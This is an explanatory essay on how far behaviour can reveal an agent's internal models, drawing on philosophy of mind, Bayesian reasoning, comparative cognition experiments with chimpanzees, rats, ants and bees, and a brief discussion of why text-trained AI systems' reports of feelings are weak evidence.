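# What behaviour can and cannot show about an agent's internal models

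## What is an internal model, and what does behaviour consist of?

An internal model is something inside an agent whose states represent states of the world and which the agent can use to predict or plan. A traveller's memory of a city's streets is an everyday example. People attribute internal models to animals, machines and one another mostly on the basis of behaviour, because behaviour is usually all they can see. Philosophers, psychologists and control theorists disagree about how much behaviour narrows down what is inside an agent, and about whether anything is left to find out once all the behaviour is known.

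In one kind of experiment, which psychologists have run since the 1940s, a rat learns to reach food through a long, bent corridor. The experimenter then blocks the corridor and opens several new paths, one of which runs straight to the food. If the rat takes that path, it may be using a map: it has stored the layout, keeps track of where it is, and works out the direction of a path it has never walked. If the map also lets the rat predict which place it will reach by taking a given turning from a given spot, the map is a world model, an internal model of what state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. But the rat may instead be following a simpler rule, such as "walk towards the lamp" if a lamp hangs over the food. A rat following that rule would take the same path as one using a map, without needing to store the layout.

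### Three kinds of behavioural evidence

A researcher has only a behavioural record, which is the finite set of observed actions and the inputs that preceded them. The record might cover one rat, one lamp and the one path the rat took. Infinitely many rules would have produced that record, and many of them give different predictions for what the rat will do tomorrow.

The policy is the full rule from every possible history of inputs to the agent's next action, including histories that never occur. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes an imaginary theorist with this knowledge, who knows how a system would respond to any number of input sequences over any number of trials. Nobody has ever known a rat's full policy, but the idealisation is useful because it separates a shortage of data from a limit on what this kind of data could ever show. If two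 accounts of how the rat works internally imply the same policy, observing more of its behaviour won't help us choose between them.

Experimenters can't collect the whole policy, but they can choose which parts of it to sample, and a good experimenter picks a situation in which the rival accounts predict different behaviour. If the experimenter moves the lamp to the opposite wall and leaves the food where it was, the rat with a map should still head for the food, and the lamp-follower should walk the wrong way. The responses to such tests are a small part of the policy, so they can't reveal more than the whole policy would. But they are the strongest evidence anyone can get, and a handful of them can be more informative than a thousand runs with the lamp in its old place.

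A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the experimenter takes only two hypotheses seriously, the map and the lamp rule. Her prior is the probability she gives each one before the run, say 0.3 for the map and 0.7 for the lamp rule. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to what she then observes. Rats dawdle and get distracted, so suppose that with the lamp over the food either sort of rat takes the short cut with probability 0.8. The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the observation, and Bayes' rule gives it: multiply prior by likelihood, then divide by the total over all the hypotheses. When the rat takes the short cut, the posterior for the map is

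(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.3.

The probabilities of the two hypotheses have not changed, and they would not change after a thousand runs, because each run multiplies both weights by the same factor. She then moves the lamp. The short cut still has a probability of 0.8 under the map, but only 0.1 under the lamp rule. If the rat takes the short cut, the posterior for the map is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77, and a second independent run with the same result raises it to about 0.96.

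A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the stated kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. When the lamp hangs over the food, the rat's way of finding the food is not identifiable from its choice of path. Moving the lamp makes it identifiable, but only on the assumption that the map and the lamp rule are the only possibilities. Suppose a colleague points out that the rat may smell the food, and the experimenter revises her priors to 0.3 for the map, 0.5 for the lamp rule and 0.2 for smell. Smell, like the map, gives the short cut a probability of 0.8 wherever the lamp hangs. If the rat keeps taking the short cut, the probability of the lamp rule falls towards zero and that of the map approaches 0.6, but more runs cannot raise it further. To distinguish the map from smell, she needs an experiment that controls for smell.

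Prior and likelihood together make up a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, describe how such a model can run from causes to observations, to predict, and from observations to causes, to infer. In the example, the experimenter has a generative model of the rat. Someone who credits the rat with a map may be crediting it with a generative model of the maze. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that the hidden states in an organism's model need not resemble the real causes outside, so a rat could have a good model of a maze without anything in its head that looks like a floor plan.

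### Four claims that people run together

"The rat has a map" can mean several things. A modest reading is that some of the rat's internal states carry information about the world, so someone who knew those states could better guess where the food is. Even very simple creatures meet this standard. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which tends downward in the northern hemisphere. The bacteria swim along it into deeper water, away from the oxygen that poisons them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses these bacteria to present the philosopher Fred Dretske's view. Dretske would say that the magnet represents the direction of oxygen-poor water because its function is to indicate that direction, but he would not credit the bacterium with full-fledged beliefs.

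Nothing in the magnet predicts anything. An agent's states encode a predictive model only if they specify which events would follow from which, including what the agent would encounter if it went the other way.

An agent can encode a model without using it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He possesses the information in one sense, but it can't guide anything he does. A rat's brain might likewise contain an accurate layout of the maze that plays no part in its choice of path, because the rat steers only by a lamp. If an agent does use its model to act, the model is a cause of the action, so changing the model should change the action to match.

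Another claim is that an observer can describe the agent as if it had a model. An as-if description fits what a system does without implying that the system has matching parts inside. McGregor and colleagues show that every system in their framework can be interpreted as acting optimally for some goal in some environment that it "believes" it is in, though the interpretation may be trivial. The mere existence of an as-if description is therefore not evidence about what is inside the system, but a short description that predicts a great deal may be.

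If an agent uses a model, it must encode one, and if that model is reasonably accurate, the agent's states carry information about what is modelled. The claim that an agent behaves as if it had a model implies none of these things. The usual mistake is to conclude that an agent plans with a model because its states carry information or because an as-if description fits its behaviour.

### Being a model and having one

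A related distinction is between being a model and having one, terms that later writers credit to *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018). Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, illustrate it with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the shaft spins faster, two weights swing outward and upward, and a linkage closes the throttle. The position of the weights tracks the engine's speed, and an observer can describe the governor as inferring that speed and correcting it. For Seth and colleagues, the governor is a model of its environment from the observer's point of view, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to draw inferences. They reserve "having" for systems such as brains, where researchers propose that the system itself implements a generative model and works to reduce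 its prediction errors. They suggest that much may depend on the difference, including imagination and the ability to consider what would have happened otherwise.

According to Seth and colleagues, a researcher may claim that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The map hypothesis would pass if it led someone to predict the short cut before any rat had taken one. This is a sensible rule for deciding which hypotheses to pursue, but a weaker guide to what is inside the rat, because a fruitful hypothesis can still be false. The rat might have been following the lamp rule all along. Seth and colleagues add that the distinction is a matter of degree.

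Usage is not settled either. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that an agent "has a model" when an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently as inputs arrive. They concede that "is a model" would describe their work equally well, because the interpretation is partly the observer's choice. Proponents of the free energy principle, a general theory of systems that persist, tend to say that a system is a model. *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) gives the rough formulation that any such system must entail or instantiate a model of its environment. When a writer in this literature uses the phrase "has a model", it helps to check which of the four claims they mean.

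### Is there a further fact?

Realists about representation think that even if someone collected the rat's whole policy, there would still be something to find out. On their view, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, ready for use in reasoning, and behaviour is evidence of the representation, as tracks are evidence of a deer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view but disagree about the format of the representations. Jerry Fodor held that they are sentences in a "language of thought". Others think they are more like maps, partly because moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to work out each change separately.

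Dispositionalists start from the pattern of behaviour instead. The Encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in his head. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, says that you believe there is beer in the fridge if you go there when you want one, say "yes" when someone asks whether there is any, and show surprise when the shelf is empty, whatever machinery produces these responses. He also counts dispositions to feel surprise and to draw conclusions, which takes his version some way beyond behaviourism. Even a complete policy could therefore leave out part of what he thinks matters, because it records only outputs.

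There are good standard objections to the older, purely behavioural versions of dispositionalism. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help, so it is hard to say which behaviour belongs to the belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires. And a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might never have shown it. Representationalists add that dispositional accounts are shallow because they describe a pattern without explaining its cause. Schwitzgebel replies that we call people extraverted without requiring an inner switch set to "E". This seems a fair reply about what the word "belief" means. He also claims that dispositionalism deals better with people who half-believe something, but this is disputed, and Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that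 his improvements to the older view fail.

According to Dennett, an opponent could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from its physics (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but with a good machine both are hopeless in practice. The opponent can instead take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and wants to win, then working out which move would be most rational. People take this stance towards animals all the time, as when they predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go towards the cheese. In 1971 Dennett called doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs misplaced, because he had claimed only that people can predict what it does by ascribing beliefs to it.

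*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. Sending a grid of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few stray specks, a message such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is much shorter. Dennett proposes that a pattern really exists in data whenever some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Similarly, "it knows where the food is" can describe a rat's movements more briefly than a list of every movement. Fodor would say that beliefs are real only if the pattern in the behaviour also appears as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett answers that selection can produce orderly behaviour without any inner copy of the order, much as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

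The positions differ most sharply over what counts as a mistake. For a realist, it is a mistake to credit a lamp-following rat with a map, even if every prediction made on that basis comes true. For a dispositionalist, the typical mistake is to generalise from part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel describes a man who sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent but is surprised when a woman says something clever in a meeting. It is wrong to credit him with the belief because of what he argues, and also wrong to flatly deny that he has it, because he is somewhere in between. Dennett allows that an interpretation can be plain wrong, for instance when its defender has to keep adding stranger assumptions to save it. But he also imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, though they disagree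 about some important cases, and neither finds anything in his failed predictions that would improve his account. Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that it would be a mistake to insist on one.

So if the rat follows the moved lamp to the wrong wall, a dispositionalist has as much reason as a realist to withdraw the claim that it knew where the food was. The two disagree only about cases where two rats would behave the same way in every situation but differ inside, and even then they disagree primarily about belief. Schwitzgebel accepts that investigators of cognitive architecture may find representations, but he argues that "representation is not belief". Whether the rat knows where the food is may then be a matter of its dispositions, but whether it gets there by computing with a stored layout is a question about mechanism,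 for which behaviour can only be evidence.

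## When do similar behaviour and a shared niche point to a similar internal model?

People who treat behaviour as evidence about a mechanism usually start from their own case, where they think they know both the behaviour and what produces it. When a neighbour or a chimpanzee does what they would do in the same situation, they conclude that the reason is much the same.

### Arguing from one's own case

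John Stuart Mill gave a well-known version of this argument from analogy in 1865, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes. It has three premises:

1. In my own case, a body like this one is a condition of having feelings, and feelings cause certain outward acts.
2. Other people have bodies like mine.
3. They also perform those acts.

So other people probably have feelings too. Bertrand Russell, another defender of this argument, reasoned that if every B I can check is caused by an A, then most B's I can't check probably are too.

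The usual objection is that this generalises from one case. John Dupré, whom Benham quotes, thought that an induction from one person to billions hardly counted as an argument. A. J. Ayer replied that there are countless cases, since each of us has observed our own pains and winces together many times. This reply doesn't help much, because those observations all come from one person. Similarly, someone who has opened a single clock a thousand times has excellent evidence about that clock, but still can't say whether the one next door runs on a spring or a battery.

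Alec Hyslop has a better reply. He grants that similar effects can have different causes, so your wince might have a cause quite unlike mine. But similar causes do have similar effects, so if states of my brain cause my feelings, similar states of your brain should cause similar feelings in you. This argument relies much more on the similarity of our bodies than on the similarity of our behaviour. It therefore supports conclusions about other people well, about a rat less well, and about a creature with a very different kind of body hardly at all.

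Robert Pargetter tried to justify belief in other minds without appealing to one's own case. He argued that I should believe in other minds, as a physicist believes in electrons, because they explain what we observe better than any alternative. The alternatives he considers are that God works other people like puppets, that I alone have mental states behind my behaviour, and that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine. Hardly anyone finds these plausible. The argument can also apply to animals that neither look nor act like us. But an inference to the best explanation is weaker when the rival explanations are plausible, as they are with animals. A lamp rule, for example, explains a rat's short cut perfectly well. Andrew Melnyk also objects that gross behaviour wouldn't be enough to support belief in another mind without help from one's own case.

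### Morgan's canon and the family tree

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for choosing among such competing explanations, known as Morgan's canon. We should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, writers were misrepresenting this as a rule of simplicity as early as 1899. Morgan rejected simplicity as a test of truth and defended the canon on evolutionary grounds. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) traces his argument to the assumptions that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already does everything the animal needs, the higher one would have brought no advantage, so we should expect it to be absent.

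Clatterbuck and Sober think that philosophers have been wrong to call this argument fatally flawed, and it does seem to work given its assumptions. But it requires the lower faculty to suffice for everything the animal does in its life, and an experimenter typically shows only that it suffices for one task in one laboratory. A weaker rule is then safer. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) distinguishes a "razor of silence", by which we leave the higher faculty out of our claims, from a "razor of denial", by which we say that the animal lacks it. Leaving out the higher faculty carries no risk, because "the rat follows the lamp" can't be less probable than "the rat follows the lamp and also has a map", but we need a further reason to say that the rat has no map.

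Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* lists several other critics of the rule. Some complain that nobody has made "higher" and "lower" precise, others that different kinds of simplicity favour different conclusions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions another defence of the rule, that it guards against our habit of seeing human traits in things that aren't human. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel demonstrated this habit in 1944 with a film of moving geometric shapes, which almost all their volunteers described in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. But guarding against one mistake can encourage the opposite one, which the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial".

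De Waal's own case for continuity between humans and other apes relies on a different kind of simplicity, which biologists use to reconstruct family trees. Cladistic parsimony favours the hypothesis that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. Take four species:

```
            ┌── A
      ┌─────┤
      │     └── B
  ────┤
      │     ┌── C
      └─────┤
            └── D
```

Suppose A and B share a behaviour that C and D lack, and A produces it by mechanism M. If B also uses M, then M only had to evolve once, on the branch leading to the ancestor of A and B. If B uses a different mechanism, N, the tree needs two changes. Cladistic parsimony therefore favours the hypothesis that B uses M. De Waal applies this argument to humans (A) and chimpanzees (B). He reasons that humans comfort their young because they feel empathy, and chimpanzees comfort theirs, so chimpanzees feel empathy too.

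Now suppose that only A and D show the behaviour. If both inherited M from a common ancestor, M arose at the root and then disappeared in B and in C, which makes three changes. Two separate origins need only two changes, whether D evolved M or N, so the count no longer gives a reason to prefer either mechanism. More distant relatives usually have more species between them, and each group of those species that lacks the behaviour adds another loss to the count for a shared origin.

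Counting changes also treats them all as equally hard, but some may be easy, and a hard one may still have happened. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the gap between human and animal minds is deep, and that a difference in how humans represent and reason about relations appears in nearly every domain of cognition. If they are right, at least one large change happened on the short evolutionary branch leading to humans.

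Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, keeps a modest part of de Waal's conclusion. If humans have a trait, that raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, but it may not raise it very far. Some invented numbers show how kinship matters. Say that the common ancestor had the trait with probability 0.1. Each line of descent had a 0.05 chance of gaining it if the ancestor lacked it, and a 0.1 chance of losing it if the ancestor had it. Before we look at humans, the probability that chimpanzees have the trait is

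0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

The probability that both humans and chimpanzees have the trait is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 0.083. Dividing this by 0.135, the probability that humans have it, gives a probability of about 0.62 that chimpanzees have the trait if humans do. A distant relative has had more time to change, so suppose the chance of gaining the trait is 0.1 and the chance of losing it is 0.5. The probability that the relative has the trait starts out nearly the same, at 0.14, but rises only to 0.24 once we learn that humans have it.

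### What a shared niche adds

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal senses it and acts in it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a plant for a mammal and responds to the smell of butyric acid from its skin, and then to its warmth. Most of what a fox notices in the same meadow is not part of the tick's Umwelt. A researcher can therefore learn from an animal's niche what the animal must tell apart, and often what it must predict. The tick has to tell mammals from everything else, but it doesn't need a model of a mammal to do so, because the smell is enough in its meadow.

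Different mechanisms can meet the same demand. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but a bat's wing consists of extended digits, a bird's wing is a modified forelimb, and an insect's grew out of its exoskeleton. Their wings share the properties flight requires, such as rigidity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* compares this with a possible case of convergence in memory. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, so they don't look for worms that will have gone off. Cuttlefish also seem to keep track of what they ate, where and when, although their ancestors diverged from those of the jays over 550 million years ago. If both have the same kind of memory, they probably evolved it separately in response to similar foraging problems. Alternatively, their memories may be like the wings, with the same function but quite different construction.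 Paul Griffiths warns that organisms and their niches evolve together, so one can't assume that a mind evolved to solve the problem its owner faces today.

A shared niche can even weaken the evidence from shared success. By what Sober calls the law of likelihood, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. A jay that couldn't find its stores would go hungry, so any jay alive today probably finds them, whatever mechanism it uses. Suppose that an animal succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has our sort of internal model and 0.6 if it has something else. Success then multiplies the odds on a shared model by only 1.5. A shared mistake can do far more. If both species misjudge things in the same odd way, and nothing in the niche calls for it, the mistake might have a probability of 0.7 under a shared model and 0.1 otherwise. That multiplies the odds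 by 7, provided that the mistake and the success are independent once we fix the mechanism. Starting from the two probabilities that kinship gave:

| | From kinship | After a shared success | After a shared mistake as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Distant relative | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

Similarly, Alex Taylor and colleagues urge researchers to look for "signatures", the whole pattern of an animal's errors, limits and biases, rather than success at a task.

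A shared niche can also be evidence for a shared model. If only one kind of mechanism could meet the niche's demand, two unrelated animals that both meet it must both have that mechanism, just as every wing must be stiff enough to bear a load. But engineers know roughly what a wing has to be like, and nobody knows nearly as well which mechanisms could let an animal remember where the worms are.

### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

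Chimpanzees are our close relatives and, like us, live among rivals whose next move matters to them. If similar behaviour and a shared niche point to a similar internal model in any animal, they should do so in chimpanzees. Yet researchers have disagreed since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states. The question is whether chimpanzees have an internal model of what others see, want or believe, or only use others' behaviour to predict what they will do next.

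Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. In the main tests, one piece lay in the open and the other behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinate got a head start, so it had to choose before the dominant chimpanzee moved. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece, and the researchers concluded that subordinates knew what the dominant chimpanzee could see.

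Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat this with seven chimpanzees in eight experiments. Their subordinates also got more hidden food than visible food, but this could happen without any insight into what the rival can see, since the dominant takes the piece it sees and leaves the other. Which piece the subordinate approaches first is more informative, and they found no preference for hidden food on that measure. Some subjects tended to approach the hidden piece first, but they went just as readily to barriers that didn't block the rival's view. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also point out that the original experimenters had judged the first approach by agreeing between themselves after each trial, without video. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, later found the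 preference again, but only in some arrangements of the space. They suggest that a chimpanzee's strategy may depend on how intense the competition is. That is plausible, but the claim that chimpanzees have an ability is harder to refute if the ability is said to appear only under some conditions.

Even a perfect replication would not solve what the philosopher Robert Lurz calls the logical problem. A chimpanzee can't directly observe what a rival sees, so it has to go by cues such as where the rival is facing and what stands in between. It might use these cues to work out what the rival sees, and from that what the rival will do. But a chimpanzee that had learned to go straight from the cues to the action would make the same prediction. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that chimpanzees know many such regularities, and conclude that the results can be explained without assuming that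 they also reason about mental states. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call reply that this explanation needs a new rule for every experiment, whereas one hypothesis about seeing covers them all. Both sides can claim the simpler theory, since Povinelli and Vonk posit fewer kinds of inner state and Tomasello and Call posit fewer rules.

Sober's solution is to test for an inner state by looking at two responses together, since no single response would reveal it. In experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues, a human took food away if he saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and chimpanzees came to prefer ways of reaching that he couldn't detect. Suppose that 60 per cent of chimpanzees choose the route he can't see and 60 per cent the one he can't hear. If the situation triggers each choice by a separate rule, the choices are independent and about 36 per cent of the animals should make both.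 If one inner state, such as a belief about what the human can perceive, causes both choices, more than 36 per cent should make both.

This does not establish mind reading. *Snipping or Editing?* points out that Povinelli and Vonk's behaviour reader also has an intermediate stage, a network of learned regularities, which might link the two choices just as well. So might a general tendency in some animals to be more careful. Sober says of another case that evidence for a common cause isn't yet evidence of what that cause is. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also finds Sober's reply to the logical problem inadequate, and applies simplicity to the model inside the chimpanzee's head. A statistical model with fewer adjustable parameters often predicts new data better because it is less likely to fit the accidents of the old data. An animal that linked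 each of five cues directly to each of four actions would have twenty links to learn. If it connected them all through one intermediate state, "he sees it", it would have only nine. Natural selection might favour having fewer links to learn. This is a reason mind reading could have evolved, but it doesn't show that it did in chimpanzees.

Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which an animal first wears goggles that it can or can't see through, then watches someone else wearing goggles that look the same. The animal has never seen anyone behave in them, so it can't rely on a rule learned from watching others wear them. Karg et al. (2015) ran versions of this test with chimpanzees, which failed when they had to follow a masked person's gaze but succeeded when they were trying to steal a competitor's food.

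Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the idea with a test of false belief. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape first faced a cloth barrier for about five minutes. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and translucent up close for the other 24, but the two kinds looked identical from a distance. The next day, after a short reminder, every ape watched the same film while a tracker recorded its gaze. In the film, an actor watches someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then ducks behind the barrier. The costumed figure moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The actor comes back and reaches towards the middle for six seconds.

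If the barrier was opaque, the actor should still expect to find the object in the first box. The apes who had encountered the opaque barrier looked longer at that box (p = 0.019), while the others showed no preference, and the two groups differed (p = 0.033). This result is encouraging but statistically weak. The groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46), and the looking-time comparison included only 30 of the 47 apes, presumably because the score is undefined for an ape that looked at neither box. Researchers had also struggled to replicate this version of the film test with humans, which is why Kano and colleagues chose it as the more stringent one.

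The experiment also leaves other interpretations open. An ape behind an opaque barrier learns that it can't see, but also that it can't follow an object or act on it from there. It might expect the same of the actor without thinking about sight at all. Lurz similarly objects that the ape may attribute only a clear or blocked line of gaze, which is a fact about geometry. Still, the experiment rules out the simplest behaviour rules. Any remaining rule must include a step from the ape's own case to someone else's, which is a kind of argument from analogy, this time made by the ape. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports a negative result, which is consistent with dogs being more distantly related to us than apes are. But chimpanzees have also failed some versions of the test, so one failure by dogs isn't strong evidence of a difference.

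### When the behaviour is a copy

These inferences all assume that the behaviour comes from the animal's own way of dealing with the world. An artificial system trained on human text, unlike a crab that nurses an injured claw, has learned from many descriptions of people in pain. If it has learned to continue such text well, it will describe pain whether or not it feels any. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. The system's descriptions of pain are almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so they provide very little evidence either way. The resemblance between the system and a human does have a common cause, but that cause is a body of writing, and the two need not share a mechanism.

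The problem removes one piece of evidence for a mind but is not evidence against one. Susan Schneider has suggested keeping talk of consciousness out of the training material and seeing whether the system arrives at the idea unaided. But it is hard to be sure that such a filter has worked, because so much ordinary writing touches on what people feel. Another response is to ignore what the system says and examine how it works. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, explain why this only partly solves the problem for consciousness. All tests of consciousness ultimately depend on behavioural reports, because scientists trust a sign inside the brain only once they have found that it accompanies what people say they experience. If a chip replaced part of a patient's brain and did the same processing, the patient would give the same reports in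 every experiment, so no result could show that the experience had gone.

Internal models are easier to investigate than feelings, because an investigator can look for one and test whether the system uses it without relying on reports of experience. The gaming problem is also narrower for internal models, because it affects only behaviour that the system could have copied from its training text. If no text describes the route through a maze, the system can't have copied it, though it may still get through by following a simple rule, without an internal model of the maze.

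## Can experiments on animals tell a map in the head from simpler rules?

Psychologists have long disputed whether an animal gets through a maze by a simple rule or with an internal model of the maze. In the 1940s the prevailing view was that a rat learns a chain of habits. It sees one corner and turns left, sees the next and turns right, and the food at the end strengthens each habit. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that the rat also learns where things are, and he called this knowledge a cognitive map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024), most researchers now say an animal has a cognitive map only if it represents several places in a single coordinate system, so that it can work out a path from any of them to any other.

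### Tolman's rats

Some of Tolman's evidence came from latent learning. Rats that have wandered through a maze with no food in it learn the way to food faster when an experimenter later provides some. No reward had strengthened any of their turns while they wandered, so they must have learned something besides habits that depend on reward.

But what the rats learned need not be a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) considers whether it could be a successor representation, a table that gives, for each pair of places, how often the animal can expect to visit the second soon after being in the first, given how it usually moves. Once the animal finds food, it can work out the value of its current place by multiplying each entry in that place's row by the food at the corresponding place and adding up the results. Because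 the table reflects the animal's habits as well as the maze's layout, it would help explain why the way rats explore beforehand affects how well they learn later, which a map of the layout alone would not lead us to expect.

Tolman also ran the experiment with the blocked corridor and the straight new path to the food, working with Ritchie and Kalish in 1946. According to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026), the three researchers trained 56 female rats on a runway that began at a table, with a lamp behind the food as the only light in the room. For the test, they removed the food box and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) took a path that ended close to where the food had been. Chance would have given about 8 per cent, because the researchers counted only 12 of the paths. They left out six shorter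 paths that led away from the food, and let any rat that picked one of those choose again.

Later researchers have mostly failed to get this result. Duvelle and Grieves found 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. They sorted the experiments by which kind of path the subjects preferred:

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the old, blocked path | 32% |
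| No preference | 26% |
| The short cut | 17% |
| Some other, unremarkable path | 13% |
| Towards or away from a light | 6% |
| The outermost path | 6% |

The replications give little support to critics' long-standing suspicion that Tolman's rats simply walked towards the lamp. In one, Gentry and colleagues put both the food and the lamp on the far side of the table from where the runway began. One new path led straight to them, but most rats chose a path beside the old runway and so walked away from both. Only people in virtual mazes reliably followed the light. Still, Tolman never moved his lamp, so nobody can rule out that his rats followed it, and he may have overlooked other cues. A year later, in the same laboratory, Ritchie found that rats in another maze were steering by the position of their home cages.

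Rats' failures to take the short cut are not good evidence that they lack a map, either. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual version of the maze. Duvelle and Grieves report that these people could draw reasonably accurate plans of it whether or not they had taken the short cut. A short cut is evidence of a map only if it is new, but a rat that suddenly faces a dozen new paths may explore or become frightened instead of heading for food. In one replication, 53 per cent of the rats made no final choice.

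### Finding the way without a map

Even a reliable short cut might not need a map. An animal that keeps track of its own movements can return in a straight line over ground it has never crossed. This is path integration. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north. If it adds up its movements as it goes, its running total is (30, 40), and the way home is the same vector reversed:

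−(30, 40) = (−30, −40), with length √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres.

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* gets its directions from the sun and its distances by counting steps, according to *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* (2026). Errors build up with distance. Here the direct route home runs about 37 degrees west of due south, and an ant whose heading was wrong by 5 degrees would miss its nest by over 4 metres.

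The same arithmetic can produce a short cut between two feeding places. Say the ant also remembers that there is food at (60, 0), 60 metres due east of the nest. From (30, 40), it can add the vector home to the vector from home to the food:

(−30, −40) + (60, 0) = (30, −40).

The ant has used two stored vectors, and no memory of anything it saw, to work out a straight path of 50 metres to the south-east that it has never walked.

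A researcher can reveal path integration by picking the ant up at (30, 40) and releasing it 100 metres further east. The ant's step count doesn't include this move, so it will walk the same 50 metres in the same direction as it would have from (30, 40), and look for its nest 100 metres east of the real one. An ant that knew where it was would not make this mistake.

Ants can also find their way home using remembered views. They learn the panorama around the nest on short walks before they begin to forage. When they are away from the nest, they compare what they see with the stored views and go in the direction that makes the mismatch smallest. In Cartwright and Collett's "snapshot" model, an animal stores many such views, each with a vector towards a goal. Path integration can supply these vectors while the animal is learning, and afterwards the views can correct errors in path integration.

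Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, turned these alternatives into conditions. A short cut counts as evidence for a map only if:

1. the animal has never taken that path before;
2. it isn't using path integration;
3. it isn't recognising familiar landmarks from a new angle and moving towards them.

Bennett found no experiment on any animal, including humans, that met all three of his conditions, or even the last two. For instance, chimpanzees that had watched an experimenter hide food around an enclosure later took short cuts to it without retracing his route. But they knew the enclosure well, and may have walked towards landmarks near the food. Bennett concluded that researchers should stop using the term "cognitive map". That seems too drastic, since his conditions describe quite well what a better experiment would look like.

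### Displaced bees

The bee dispute began in 1986, when James Gould reported that honeybees flew a new short cut between two feeding sites. According to Bennett, other groups either failed to repeat the result or repeated it only where prominent landmarks near one site were visible from the other.

Researchers learned more once they could track single bees across whole fields by radar. Randolf Menzel's group in Berlin caught bees as they were about to leave a feeder for the hive, and released them elsewhere in the area they had explored. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, a bee first flew the vector that would have taken it home from the feeder, just as the ant would. After searching for a while, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and from there to the hive, though it could see neither when it began this straight flight.

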